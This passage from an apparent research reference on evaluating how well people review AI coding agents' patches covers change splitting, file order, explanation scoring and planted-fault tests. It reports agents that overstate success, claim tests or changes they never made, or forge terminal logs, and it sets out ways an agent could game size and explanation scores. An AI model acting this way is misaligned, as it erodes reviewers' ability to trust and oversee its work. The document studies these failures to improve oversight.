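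*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that the amount of code a typical regular contributor submits to open-source AI research repositories on GitHub rose by 183% between early 2024 and mid-2026. Meanwhile, the rate of comments on pull requests fell to 36% of its early 2024 level where there were traces of AI use, and to 46% where there were none. Fewer comments could mean cleaner code, but they could also mean that reviewers were skimming.

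These figures describe workload, and Meta doesn't equate size with risk. Its automated review system includes a model that estimates how likely a change is to cause an incident and an AI reviewer that can approve large but trivial clean-ups. When changes come from a fixed script, such as one that updates every use of an old function, engineers approve the script once and the system doesn't review each change separately.

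A reviewability study can borrow this idea by reporting mechanically changed lines separately. If an agent renames a function in 400 places and supplies the command that did it, a reviewer can run the command and check that it produces the same result. The reviewer then has to read only the command and whatever the agent changed by hand.

Engineers at Rootly, a software company, say that the size of a change has "stopped being the useful signal" and that its "blast radius", meaning how much it could break, matters instead (quoted in InfoQ, 2026). They release important features switched off, then turn them on for a few users at a time. This is a sensible way to limit the damage from faults that reviewers miss, but it doesn't make those faults easier to see in review.

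### One pull request or two

The size of a change doesn't measure how an agent organises its work. A 100-line change might fix one bug, or it might fix a bug, rename some variables and add a feature. Programmers call changes with several unrelated purposes "tangled" and generally dislike reviewing them.

*The Effects of Change Decomposition on Code Review* (Di Biase, Bruntink and colleagues, 2019) tested whether untangling a change helps reviewers. The 28 participants were 12 professional developers, 6 PhD students and 10 master's students. They all worked on a Java version of Pac-Man with about 3,000 lines, and first added three features to it to get to know the program.

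The participants then reviewed two changes. One gave an enemy in the game a new way of choosing its moves, and the other moved a method that all the enemies shared into a common parent class. Together the changes came to about 100 lines in seven files, and the researchers had planted three faults in them. Half the participants received both changes in one pull request, and the other half received two pull requests, one for each change. The researchers assigned people to the groups at random, after balancing for experience and knowledge of the game. There was no time limit.

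| | One tangled pull request | Two separate pull requests | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Faults found, out of 42** | 20 | 17 | 0.6 |
| **False alarms** | 6 | 1 | 0.03 |
| **Suggested improvements** | 7 | 19 | 0.4 |
| **Median review time** | 13 min 51 s | 12 min 39 s | 0.66 |
| **Median time to first fault found** | 5 min 4 s | 4 min 57 s | 0.79 |
| **Median further time to second fault** | 3 min 42 s | 6 min 15 s | 0.17 |

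The maximum of 42 is 14 reviewers times three faults, so reviewers caught 48% of the faults in the tangled change and 40% in the separate ones. Understanding did not differ significantly either, and both groups could say what the changes were for. But the group with two pull requests rated the work as better organised, and that difference was significant.

Of the outcomes in the table, only false alarms, where a reviewer reported a fault in code that was fine, differed significantly. For instance, one reviewer of the tangled change wanted to remove a variable as unused, but the program needed it to control a loop. In screen recordings, reviewers of the tangled change tended to look less at the surrounding code before commenting, which may explain the difference.

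The result for false alarms is promising but fragile, because it rests on seven comments and the researchers tested several outcomes without adjusting for the number of tests. The p-value of 0.03 would no longer be significant after a standard correction for just the top three rows of the table. The participants also only left comments and never had to accept or reject the change, so a false alarm here is not the same as an over-rejection.

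The result for faults found is even less certain. Only one of the 28 people found the third fault, so the comparison depends on the other two. In a rough calculation from the published averages, the 95% range for the effect of separating the changes runs from a catch rate 26 percentage points lower to one 12 points higher, so the experiment doesn't rule out an effect. It was also a mild test, since even the tangled version was only about 100 lines long. Tao and Kim (2015), which di Biase and colleagues set out to replicate, had found that students did better on review tasks when the changes were untangled and took about the same time.

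### The order of the files

Most reviewers start with the first file on the screen. GitHub and similar tools sort files alphabetically, so a file's name can affect how carefully a reviewer reads it.

Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (*First Come First Served*, 2022) studied 219,476 pull requests to popular Java projects and found that files appearing later in a pull request received fewer comments. This held after they controlled for factors such as the number of lines added. Later files might need fewer comments, so the researchers also ran an experiment with 106 participants.

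Each participant reviewed the same five-file change, in which the first and last files each contained a fault. One fault was in code that gives shop customers a discount. Customers at membership levels 2 to 4 should get 10% off, but the program tested for levels above 2 and so left out level 2 itself. The other was a missing "break" statement, which made the program apply a second shipping charge to orders for the UK. The researchers swapped the two files for about half the participants:

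| | Found when in the first file | Found when in the last file |
|---|---|---|
| **Discount fault** | 34 of 56 (61%) | 18 of 50 (36%) |
| **Missing "break"** | 26 of 50 (52%) | 24 of 56 (43%) |

For the discount fault, moving the file from first to last cut the odds of detection by 64%. The missing "break" was also detected less often when its file came last, but that difference could easily be due to chance. On average, participants had the first file on screen for 8.6 minutes and the last for 6.1. About three-quarters of them said afterwards that position had not affected whether they found the faults.

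A 25-point difference in catch rate from file order alone is large enough to hide a real difference between two agents. Researchers should therefore fix the file order in advance or randomise it, and spread any planted faults evenly across early and late files.

The best order for reviewing the parts of a change is less clear. Baum and colleagues also tested this in their 2019 experiment, using an earlier theory about how to arrange a change so that related code appears together, but they could not reliably tell whether order affected how efficiently people reviewed. Dividing a change into several pull requests lets more files come first, but a reviewer who reads five in a row may still pay less attention to the fifth.

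### Teaching models to divide their work

In these experiments, researchers divided or arranged the code, but in *Learning Task Decomposition to Assist Humans in Competitive Programming*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) had language models divide it. Competitive programming problems require a short program that passes a set of tests, and models often write solutions with errors that are hard to locate. The team wanted models to break a solution into simpler pieces, each handling one subtask, so that a person could find and repair the faulty piece.

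They judged a division by its "assistive value", meaning how feasible it was for people to repair the divided solution and how quickly they could do so. They recorded people repairing solutions that had been split up in different ways, then gave a model these records as examples to use in criticising, revising and ranking new divisions.

In 177 hours of testing with people, the method let non-experts solve 33.3% more problems and work 3.3 times as fast. They did about as well as experts without it.

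This is the most encouraging result on division, and the effect is far larger than any di Biase and colleagues found. However, Wen and colleagues measured whether people could fix a program, while a reviewer has to decide whether it needs fixing. A reviewer with a plausible patch may stop looking sooner than someone who knows that a solution is probably faulty. The programs were also complete solutions to self-contained puzzles, not changes to a large existing project. The same approach could still work for patches if the model learned from records of people accepting and rejecting them, with catch rate and over-rejection rate replacing repair as the measures.

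### Criteria for a good division

Measuring assistive value directly takes a lot of people's time. A quicker approach is to score the division itself on three criteria: each part has one purpose, each part builds and passes its tests without the later ones, and the parts depend on one another as little as possible. The experiments give some reason to expect these criteria to help, but they did not test whether the criteria predict catch rate.

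To score purpose, two people can independently label each changed line with the purpose it serves. The score is the share of lines that belong to the main purpose of their part. Suppose one part has 60 lines of renaming and 40 lines of a bug fix, and another has the remaining 50 lines of the fix. The score is:

(60 + 50) ÷ 150 = 73%

An agent could score 100% by putting every line in its own part, so the study should also count how many parts each purpose is spread over. Here the bug fix is spread over two parts, and a better division would put all 90 of its lines in one.

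A computer can check whether the parts of a change work by applying them in order, building the program and running the tests after each one. If a change has four parts and the program fails to build only after the second, three of the four steps pass. Each new behaviour should come with a test for it. Otherwise a part can pass simply because nothing in the program uses it yet.

To measure dependencies, one can link two parts of a change whenever one uses or alters code that the other adds. If four parts have only one link between them, a reviewer can judge two of the parts entirely separately. If they have six, the most possible, the reviewer has to understand the whole change at once, and delocalised faults would be hardest to spot. Some links are harmless, such as when three parts all use one simple helper function from an earlier part. Two parts that each depend on the other should probably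 be combined.

The agent that wrote the 600-line rewrite of Django's filter code, described earlier in this reference, could have submitted it in two parts, one with 590 lines that reorganise the code without changing what it does, and one with 10 lines that add the new check and its test. The total would still be 600 lines, but the reviewer would know which 10 are meant to change the filter's behaviour, and could run the existing tests on the other 590 to see whether anything else changed. Leaving out the reorganisation would be better still, so a study needs to measure size as well as division.

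### Better scores that don't help reviewers

Once size counts towards an agent's score, the agent can improve the score in ways that leave the reviewer no better off. Compressing code is the simplest. These four lines of Python add up payments by account and skip any payment without an account number:

```python
for p in payments:
    if p.account is None:
        continue
    totals[p.account] += p.amount
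```

An agent could squeeze them into one:

```python
[totals.__setitem__(p.account, totals[p.account] + p.amount) for p in payments if p.account]
```

If the four-line version is the reference, the one-line version has a ratio of 0.25, which looks excellent even though the code is harder to read and has a new bug. Python treats 0 as false, so the short version skips payments to account 0 as well as those with no account. Counting characters or program symbols instead of lines would remove most of the benefit of squeezing code onto one line, but would reward very short variable names or fewer comments, depending on the counting rules.

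An agent can also easily look concise by leaving out tests. Haque, Ingale and Csallner, who also used AIDev, found that agent pull requests with tests are larger than those without, while merge rates are similar. An agent that learned to keep its total line count down might drop tests that a reviewer could have run, which is another reason to count tests separately.

Splitting a change can hide bloat in a similar way. If an agent divides the 90-line patch from the first table into five pull requests of 18 lines, each has a ratio of 0.9 to the 20-line reference. The reviewer still has to read 90 lines and must also work out how the five pieces fit together. Researchers should add up the parts before calculating the ratio, which is then 4.5 again.

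Even the total can mislead if later parts undo earlier ones. If one part adds a 50-line function and a later part deletes it, the function doesn't appear in the difference between the original and final code, but someone who reviews each part in turn reads 50 added lines and then 50 deleted ones. A study should report both the size of the final difference and the sum of the sizes of the parts.

The surest way to test whether a size score predicts how well reviewers judge a patch is to vary only the patch's size. Researchers could take one faulty patch and one correct patch for the same task, write a 24-line and a 90-line version of each, and run tests to confirm that the two versions behave identically. They could also divide the long version into parts. Each reviewer would see one version, with the same time limit. If the catch rate and over-rejection rate barely change between 24 and 90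 lines, the ratio of 4.5 mostly reflects tidiness. If reviewers do much worse on the long version but recover once it is divided, agents should learn to divide their work before learning to shorten it.

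## Measuring the quality of an agent's explanation

Agents usually submit a patch with a pull request description, a final summary, and often a list of tests and known risks. Reviewers use this text to decide what to read closely, and a reviewer in a hurry may read little else. Researchers can measure its quality by splitting it into claims, checking each one, and then looking for important facts that the agent left out.

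### Scoring claims and omissions

The scoring takes four steps:

1. Before reading the explanation, list the important facts about the patch. These include each change in what the program does, each new or deleted test, and each part of the request that the agent did not do.
2. Split the explanation into separate claims. "Fixed the crash and added a test" makes two.
3. Mark each claim true, false or uncheckable, using the patch and a record of the commands the agent ran.
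4. Count how many of the important facts a reader would learn from the explanation.

This gives two scores:

- accuracy = true claims ÷ (true claims + false claims)
- coverage = important facts mentioned ÷ all important facts

Suppose an online shop's software crashes whenever an order has no postcode. The crash affects both the invoice page and the file of orders that the shop exports for its accountants, and a bug report asks for a fix to both. An agent submits a patch with this description:

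> This change fixes the export crash for orders with no postcode and leaves their postcode column blank. I added tests for orders with no postcode and orders with no customer name. All existing tests pass. The export should also run faster.

The patch also makes the export skip cancelled orders, which nobody asked for, and the invoice page still crashes.

| Claim | Evidence | Mark |
|---|---|---|
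| The export no longer crashes | The new test fails on the old code and passes on the new code | True |
| The postcode column is blank | The patch writes an empty value | True |
| There is a test for a missing postcode | The test is in the patch | True |
| There is a test for a missing customer name | The patch has no such test | False |
| All existing tests pass | The record of the run shows this | True |
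| The export runs faster | Nobody measured its speed | Uncheckable |

Four of the five checkable claims are true, so accuracy is 80%. The four important facts are the postcode fix, the new test, the loss of cancelled orders and the invoice page that still crashes. The description covers only the fix and the test, so coverage is 50%.

The false claim is fairly minor, since the shop lacks a test it thinks it has, while the unreported change removes data from its accounts. Neither score reflects this difference, so a study should also report the share of explanations with a false claim or omission serious enough to change the verdict.

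Agents could inflate either score on its own. The description "Fixes the export crash" would get 100% for accuracy but 25% for coverage. Adding ten trivial but true claims, such as the names of edited files, would raise the full description's accuracy from 80% to 93%, so scorers should count only claims that matter to the decision. An agent could also get full coverage by describing every line of the change, which saves the reviewer no work. The study should therefore report the description's length as well.

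### How often agents' reports are wrong

In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) checked 435 work reports claim by claim. Work reports are the summaries agents give developers during or after a task. These came from SWE-chat, a collection of real coding sessions in public repositories. The researchers counted a claim as unfaithful if the session's records contradicted it or if it went beyond what the records supported. This is broader than "false" in the procedure above, because it includes overconfident claims that may turn out to be true.

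In 162 of the reports (37%), at least one claim was unfaithful, and 100 of these had two or more. The figures published for an automated detector imply that about one claim in five was unfaithful, with roughly six claims per report. If the unfaithful claims had been spread at random, about 70% of reports would have contained at least one, so they must have been concentrated in a minority of reports. A study should report both the share of claims that are unfaithful and the share of explanations that contain one, because 80% accuracy across claims could mean one small error in most explanations or several in a few.

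Yang and colleagues also analysed 339 claims that users had challenged and agents had then admitted were wrong or unsupported. In 69% of them, the agent had overstated its success, sometimes alongside real work. One agent tested a plugin on its own, with a stand-in for part of its host program, and told the user that it should start normally. It hung on the user's next attempt. A faithful report would have described the test and said that nobody had yet tried the plugin in the real program. The sample excludes errors that users didn't notice, so the true mix of errors may differ.

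*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen et al., 2026) examined 20,574 sessions and found that problems became less frequent over time, but inaccurate self-reporting made up a growing share of them. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Hasan and Biswas, 2026) catalogued 53 incidents in which an agent forged evidence such as terminal logs. Scorers therefore need a record from the system that ran the commands, not a copy pasted by the agent.

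Software can do some of the scoring. The detector that Yang and colleagues built on GPT-6 Astra found 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. Given only a one-line request to look for unfaithful claims, the same model found 60% of them, and 79% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. The researchers checked these results against their own labels, which may share some of the detector's errors.

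### Mismatched descriptions and merging

Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, looked for mismatches between description and code in 23,247 pull requests from the AIDev dataset. They did not check individual claims at this scale, but gave each description a score from 0 to 1:

score = 0.3 × scope + 0.4 × file types + 0.3 × task type

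Scope measures whether the length of the description suits the size of the change. File types measures whether the patch contains the kinds of file the description mentions, such as tests. Task type measures whether the wording fits the pull request's category, such as a bug fix. Two researchers labelled 600 pull requests by hand as aligned, partly aligned or misaligned, and the team used these labels to set a cut-off of 0.61.

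Only 406 pull requests (1.7%) fell below the cut-off. This is far less than the 37% that Yang and colleagues found, probably because a single bad claim makes a report unfaithful, while a low score requires a description that clearly doesn't fit the patch. On the hand-labelled sample, the score also missed 45% of the misaligned descriptions, and 26% of the descriptions it flagged were not misaligned. The shop's description would probably pass, since it reads like a bug fix and mentions tests, and the patch does contain a test.

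Gong and colleagues then classified 432 descriptions that were at least partly misaligned. In 45% of them, the agent described changes it had not made, and in 22% it left out significant changes. Another 19% were placeholders or otherwise incomplete.

Projects merged 28% of the mismatched pull requests and 80% of the others. Merging also took longer, at an average of 56 hours compared with 16. It is tempting to conclude that reviewers notice bad descriptions and lose trust in the code, but much of the difference in merge rates comes from one agent:

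| | Mismatched, share merged | Others, share merged | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All five agents** | 28% | 80% | 52 points |
| **GitHub Copilot** | 3% | 59% | 56 points |
| **The other four agents** | 62% | 82% | 20 points |

Copilot wrote 234 of the 406 mismatched pull requests, and projects merged only 8 of those 234. Some were probably unfinished drafts, since Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to watch for empty patches and phrases such as "I'm starting to work on it". A maintainer would reject an empty patch whatever its description. Mismatched pull requests were still less likely to be merged after the researchers controlled for the agent, the size of the change and the type of task, but they did not control for whether the code was correct or finished.

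Since many agent pull requests get little or no review, merge records also don't show whether anyone relied on the description. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found recorded human participation in only 16% of the agent pull requests in AIDev's popular subset, though some maintainers may have read the changes without commenting. The same doubt applies to the link that *How AI Coding Agents Communicate* (Watanabe, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) reports between well-structured descriptions and faster reviews. OpenAI Codex used the most headings and lists, and projects merged 83% of its pull requests, the highest share of the five agents. But half of the completed Codex pull requests were decided within about a minute of opening, which leaves little time for the description's layout to have made a difference.

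Other studies measure how similar two texts are in meaning. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* found that agents' pull request descriptions were slightly less similar to their commit messages than people's were (0.86 against 0.88). Ogenrwot and Businge compared descriptions with the code and found that agents scored slightly higher than people (0.94 against 0.93 on one measure). Neither result is good evidence about accuracy, because contradictory sentences such as "The export now skips cancelled orders" and "the export no longer skips cancelled orders" would probably score as very similar. A comparison with commit messages is even weaker evidence, because a change that the agent left out of both texts would not lower the score.

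### Evidence that suits the change

An explanation can be accurate and complete without giving the reviewer any way to check the code. *VeeReview* (Dautovi and Wu, 2026) tried to measure whether pull requests contain the kind of evidence their changes call for. For example, a change inside one function calls for a unit test, which checks that function alone. A change to how two components communicate calls for an integration test, which runs them together.

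They compared 1,454 agent pull requests with the same number of human ones from the same 741 repositories, matched by date and, where possible, size. An AI model judged three kinds of evidence. A fixed rule decided whether there was a unit test, by looking for test files in the patch and the repository. The table gives the share of relevant pull requests that made a change without matching evidence:

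| What changed | Matching evidence | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stated requirement | A sign that the change meets it | 64.8% | 74.0% |
| Behaviour of the whole system | System test | 56.8% | 70.1% |
| Connection between components | Integration test | 61.2% | 64.5% |
| Logic inside a component | Unit test (fixed rule) | 42.3% | 48.4% |

Dautovi and Wu had predicted that agents would do worse, but agents did better in every row, though the difference for integration tests was not statistically significant. The researchers don't present this as an established advantage for agents because their tool failed a test they had set in advance. Its verdicts had to match human labels at least 80% of the time for each kind of evidence, but matched only 4% to 60% of the time. The two human raters also barely agreed with each other, with a kappa of 0.15 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).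 When the researchers reran the tool on the same pull requests, about a quarter of its verdicts changed.

The AI judge may also have given credit for presentation. Agents linked their pull requests to a bug report or other request more often than people did (30% against 12%), and they changed test files more often. When Dautovi and Wu adjusted for these differences and for size, the agents' lead in the share of changes with matching evidence fell from 16–18 percentage points to 7–11 for the three kinds that the AI judged. For unit tests, where the description's wording could not affect the verdict, the lead fell from 6 points to about zero.

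Before a study scores the claims in agents' explanations, two people should label a sample and rewrite the instructions if they often disagree. Raters can agree if the question is narrow enough. Gong and colleagues' raters reached a kappa of 0.89 on whether a description matched its patch. A program should check whatever it can, such as whether a patch contains a test file. The AI judge in VeeReview stated 77 times that a pull request added no test, but in 21 of those cases the patch contained a test file.

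### Testing explanations on reviewers

Accuracy and coverage describe the text, not what it does to a reviewer's judgement. To measure that, researchers can show reviewers the same correct and faulty patches with and without the explanation. They should decide at random who sees it, keep the time limit the same, and never give anyone the same patch twice. Here are some invented results for two styles of explanation:

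| | Catch rate | Over-rejection rate | Balanced agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Patch only** | 50% | 30% | 60% |
| **Patch with a persuasive summary** | 35% | 15% | 60% |
| **Patch with a checkable summary** | 65% | 20% | 72.5% |

The persuasive summary raises reviewers' acceptance rate by 15 percentage points for both correct and faulty patches, so they are no better at telling the two apart. If the test had used only correct patches, this would have looked like an improvement. With the checkable summary, reviewers accept more of the correct patches and fewer of the faulty ones.

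*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) found effects like the persuasive summary's in tasks that did not involve code. With help from an AI system, 1,626 people judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. The researchers chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people working alone. Some participants saw only the AI's answer and its confidence, while others also saw an explanation, such as highlighted words in the review.

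Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on any of the tasks. For beer reviews, accuracy was 89% when people saw only the AI's answer and confidence, and 88% when they also saw an explanation of that answer. Explanations tended to raise accuracy when the AI was right, but when it was wrong, they lowered accuracy for beer reviews and logic questions. For book reviews, accuracy on the AI's mistakes rose by 5%, perhaps because most people could see those mistakes for themselves. Explanations written by a person instead of the AI did not significantly help either.

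One reason may be that an explanation directs attention to whatever supports the answer. If the AI highlights a cheerful opening sentence, a reader may stop there and miss the complaint at the end. Similarly, the shop's description would direct a reviewer to the code for postcodes and away from the cancelled orders. In a pilot study, Bansal and colleagues found that people relied less on wrong answers when the AI also highlighted evidence for the alternative. An agent could likewise give the best reason to think its patch is wrong, though in the main study, showing both sides did not significantly improve overall accuracy.

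In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that explanations failed in earlier experiments because checking them took about as much effort as doing the task. On their account, people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit of being right, so an explanation should help if it makes checking easy enough. They tested this in five studies with 731 people, who worked with a simulated AI to find the exits of mazes.

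In easy mazes, people accepted wrong answers about as often with an explanation as without one. In harder mazes, where solving the maze alone took much more effort than checking the answer, explanations reduced this overreliance. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when the explanations were easier to follow, and when correct answers earned them more money. Fok and Weld similarly argue in *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) that explanations are useful only to the extent that they let people verify the answer, and that most tasks don't allow easy verification whatever the explanation.

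Software is partly an exception, because reviewers can run it. A test named in the explanation lets them confirm in seconds that the export no longer crashes, but they still have to read the whole patch to confirm that nothing else changed. Tests can therefore make an explanation's claims quick to check without making its omissions easier to find, so a study needs to score coverage even when every claim comes with a test.

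To separate these effects, a study could give different reviewers the same patch with one of four texts:

- no explanation
- the agent's own explanation
- a corrected version, without the false claims and with the missing facts added
- the corrected version plus a command or line number for checking each claim

The corrected versions should describe what the code does without calling anything a fault. Comparing them with the agent's own text would show how much its errors hinder reviewers, and comparing them with each other would show whether pointers to checks help.

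A fifth version, in which the agent hedges every claim, would test for excessive caution. Yang and colleagues recommend including such a version when scoring reports, because a score that only penalises false claims rewards agents for leaving out real progress. Reviewers may also reject good patches if every claim is hedged.

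## Testing reviewers with planted errors

To calculate a catch rate, researchers need faulty outputs whose errors they already know. The simplest way to get them is to plant the errors. Reviewers judge a mixture of sound and damaged outputs, and the researchers count how many planted errors the reviewers find and how many sound outputs they reject.

### Errors planted in journal papers

Medical journals planted errors to test reviewers long before AI agents wrote code. In an experiment that Fiona Godlee and colleagues published in 1998, the British medical journal *BMJ* put eight errors into a paper and sent it to hundreds of its reviewers. No reviewer found more than five, and many found none.

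One of these reviewers later explained their low score in a letter to Times Higher Education. They had listed three fatal flaws, told the editors that the paper would probably never be publishable, and offered to look more closely if anyone wanted a fuller report. The experiment counted five missed errors against the reviewer, who had reached the right verdict and had good reason to stop reading.

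In *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) analysed a larger trial in which the *BMJ* sent 607 reviewers the same three papers, each with nine major and five minor errors. On average, reviewers found 2.58 of the major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or about 30% overall. Short training courses made little difference.

An earlier report on the same trial found that trained reviewers were also more likely to recommend rejection (92% and 84% in the two training groups, against 76% without training). Every paper in the trial was badly flawed, so there was no way to tell whether the training also made reviewers harsher on sound papers. A test of coding agents should therefore include some outputs with no planted error and plant only one error in each of the others.

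### The procedure

Suppose an online shop asks an agent to add discount codes that work until the end of their expiry date, once per customer. The agent's patch accepts a code if `today <= code.expiry`. Changing `<=` to `<` produces a faulty twin, which refuses every code on its last day. The full test has six steps:

1. Choose outputs that are correct.
2. Make a faulty twin of each one by planting a single error.
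3. Confirm the error by running a test that the correct twin passes and the faulty twin fails.
4. Mix the faulty twins with clean outputs, which have no planted error.
5. Assign the outputs so that no reviewer sees both twins.
6. Record each reviewer's decision, the fault they name, where they place it, and how long they take.

The first step is hard because passing the benchmark's own tests doesn't make a patch correct. Shen and colleagues found that 18.6% of the patches that pass the standard tests of SWE-bench Verified fail stronger tests. The researchers also checked all 90 of their labels against written rules and changed 11. They changed eight from wrong to correct, mostly because the failing test required a detail that wasn't in the bug report, such as the name of a helper function. They changed the other three from correct to wrong. Checking only the labels that the reviewers disputed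 would have taken less work, but then every correction would have been in the reviewers' favour.

The test that confirms a planted error must also check something the request asks for, not a detail such as the exact wording of an error message.

Sometimes the agent's own tests will expose the planted error. Discarding these cases would be unfair to agents that write thorough tests, because such tests help make a patch easy to review. But the agent would probably have noticed the failing test and fixed the error before submitting, so the study should report these cases separately.

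Planted errors must not come with clues. Zietsman (2026) planted errors in short Python functions to test AI reviewers and found that one function contained an unused piece of date-handling code that hinted at the error. One of the reviewers caught the error in all five runs with the hint, but in only two without it.

A reviewer who has seen one twin can spot the difference in the other. Seeing another agent's patch for the same task also helps, because it shows a different solution. With two agents there are four versions of each task, so the study needs four groups of reviewers:

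| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Group 1** | A, clean | A, faulty | B, clean | B, faulty |
| **Group 2** | A, faulty | B, clean | B, faulty | A, clean |
| **Group 3** | B, clean | B, faulty | A, clean | A, faulty |
| **Group 4** | B, faulty | A, clean | A, faulty | B, clean |

Every reviewer judges each task once and sees equal numbers of clean and faulty outputs from both agents. The pattern repeats for further tasks, and each reviewer gets the tasks in a random order.

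This design also lets the researchers plant the same fault in both agents' patches. They should define the fault by its effect, such as codes failing on their last day, because the agents may have written the date check differently. Any difference in how often reviewers catch it then comes from the surrounding code and explanation, or from chance.

### Sources of faults

Researchers can get faults in several ways, and the more realistic ones generally offer less control. The table shows how each might apply to the discount codes:

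| Source | Example | Realism | Control | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Small mechanical edit** | `<=` becomes `<` | Low to moderate | High | Very low, since a script can make the edits |
| **Deleted requirement** | Customers can reuse a code, because the check for this is gone | Moderate | High | Low |
| **Fault written by a model** | The patch uses the server's time zone, so codes expire hours early for some customers | Moderate to high | Moderate | Moderate, since someone has to confirm each fault |
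| **Real model mistake** | Whatever an agent actually got wrong | High | Low | High, since labelling needs strong tests and careful checking |

Mechanical edits are the easiest to produce in bulk, but they may be far too easy to catch. The AI reviewer in Zietsman's first experiment caught five textbook errors, such as a loop that ends one step early, in every run. For errors that broke the rules of a particular trade, the catch rate ranged from 0% to 100%. One function swapped the fuel reserves that aviation rules require for jets and for piston aircraft. Claude missed this in all five runs and described the swapped figures as correct, while Gemini caught it every time. The experiments were tiny, but they show how much a catch rate can depend on which errors are planted.

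Deleting a requirement mimics a common failure, in which agents report a feature as complete after building only part of it. Guo, Gu and colleagues used deletions to test AI reviewers. To catch a deletion, a reviewer usually has to compare the patch with the request instead of only reading the code.

Testing reviewers with real mistakes avoids the question of whether planted faults are realistic. Shen and colleagues used patches that agents had submitted to SWE-benchVerified. For 32 of the 55 patches they labelled wrong, however, the bug report may not require what the failing test checks. Real mistakes also don't come with a correct version that differs only in the fault. If the correct patches are for easier tasks or are much shorter, reviewers' verdicts may reflect those differences as well as the fault.

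Bugs that people have already found in existing projects are another source of real mistakes. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) introduces CRBugBench, a benchmark built from such bugs. Some came from review comments that led to a fix before merging. Others came from later bug reports, which the researchers traced back to the pull request that introduced the fault. When they checked 40 of the bugs by hand, 37 were real and could be found with the information available.

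On CRBugBench, the best AI reviewer caught 80% of the bugs that people had found before merging and 64% of those found afterwards. The gap is unsurprising, because the first group contains only bugs that a human reviewer was able to find. CRBugBench can't provide an over-rejection rate, because it counts a bug as caught if any of the reviewer's top five comments describes it, even if the other four are wrong.

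Models can write faults too. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues trained one to produce convincing wrong solutions. Faults written this way can span several lines and look natural, but researchers must still run the code to check each one, because a model asked for a subtle bug may produce harmless code.

Edits and deletions are good for comparing agents, because they can put the same fault in each agent's output. A smaller set of each agent's real mistakes can then show whether the ranking holds for the faults reviewers will actually face.

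### OpenAI's critic study

People can also write the faults by hand. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI paid contractors to do this to train and test AI critics, which are models that point out problems in code.

The contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and described each one as if they had just found it in review. They also had to check that an AI critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts, though OpenAI did not strictly enforce this. The rule made the bugs noticeably harder for both the researchers and the critics to find.

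Other contractors then reviewed the altered code. They had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code, and spent around 50 minutes on each example. Ordinary ChatGPT and CriticGPT, a critic trained on inserted bugs, still caught substantially more of the bugs than the contractors did. McAleese and colleagues attribute this mainly to the contractors' shorter reviews, and then to gaps in their knowledge of particular Python libraries and the difficulty of some bugs.

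The critics also reported more nonexistent problems than people did, and the versions that did so most often tended to catch more real bugs. People working with CriticGPT reported fewer nonexistent problems than CriticGPT alone, but more than people working without it.

A second test used natural errors, which ChatGPT had made and a contractor had already noticed. These were typically easier for people to find than the inserted errors, and less severe on average. McAleese and colleagues call this difference a key limitation. The code was also short, and reviewers had no larger project to search.

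AI reviewers have since moved on to whole projects. On CRBugBench, the best model's catch rate rose from 47.7% to 71.9% between February and July 2026. But newer models in Shen and colleagues' November experiment caught only 41% of wrong patches, all of which had passed the benchmark's standard tests. The two studies counted catches differently, which may explain some of the gap. Even so, a catch rate is hard to interpret without a description of the faults.

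### Naming the fault

The study should count a detection only if the reviewer describes what goes wrong, or points to the right code and gives a correct reason. Otherwise it would credit reviewers who reject a faulty patch for an unrelated reason, such as disliking its variable names. The comment "this refuses codes on their last day" would count even without a line number, but "line 40 looks odd" is too vague.

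Reviewers' verdicts can differ a lot from their detection of planted errors. In the *BMJ* trial, the error that reviewers found most often was a biased way of assigning patients to treatments. Over 60% of the reviewers who rejected a paper mentioned this error, so up to 40% did not. They may have had other good reasons to reject the paper, since it contained 13 other errors, but reviewers have fewer such reasons when an output has only one planted error.

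A reviewer can also raise a complaint but miss the actual error. One of Zietsman's functions estimated interest rates with a formula that the bond market doesn't use. In all five runs, the AI reviewer questioned whether the data was sorted and declared the function correct. Counting any complaint as a catch would give a detection rate of 100% for this function instead of 0%.

People who match comments to faults should work from a description of each fault written in advance, and shouldn't know which agent wrote the patch. Shen and colleagues had two AI models mark each rejection of a wrong patch as naming the fault, partly naming it, or describing something else. Most rejections named the fault. The researchers mixed complaints about correct patches with an equal number about wrong patches, so that the models could not tell which were false alarms. No person checked the models' marks, though,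 and a study of human reviewers should have people mark at least a sample.

Reviewers will sometimes find a real fault in a supposedly clean output. The researchers should confirm it by running the code, then correct the label for every reviewer who saw that output.

### Separating detection from strictness

Suppose reviewers judge 30 faulty and 30 clean outputs from each of two agents:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
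|---|---|---|
| **Faulty outputs rejected** | 24 of 30 | 27 of 30 |
| **Clean outputs rejected** | 6 of 30 | 18 of 30 |
| **Catch rate** | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| **Over-rejection rate** | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| **Discrimination index *d′*** | 1.68 | 1.03 |

Reviewers caught a higher share of agent B's faults, but they also rejected 60% of B's clean outputs. B's faults may have been easier to find, or reviewers may simply have been more willing to reject anything B wrote.

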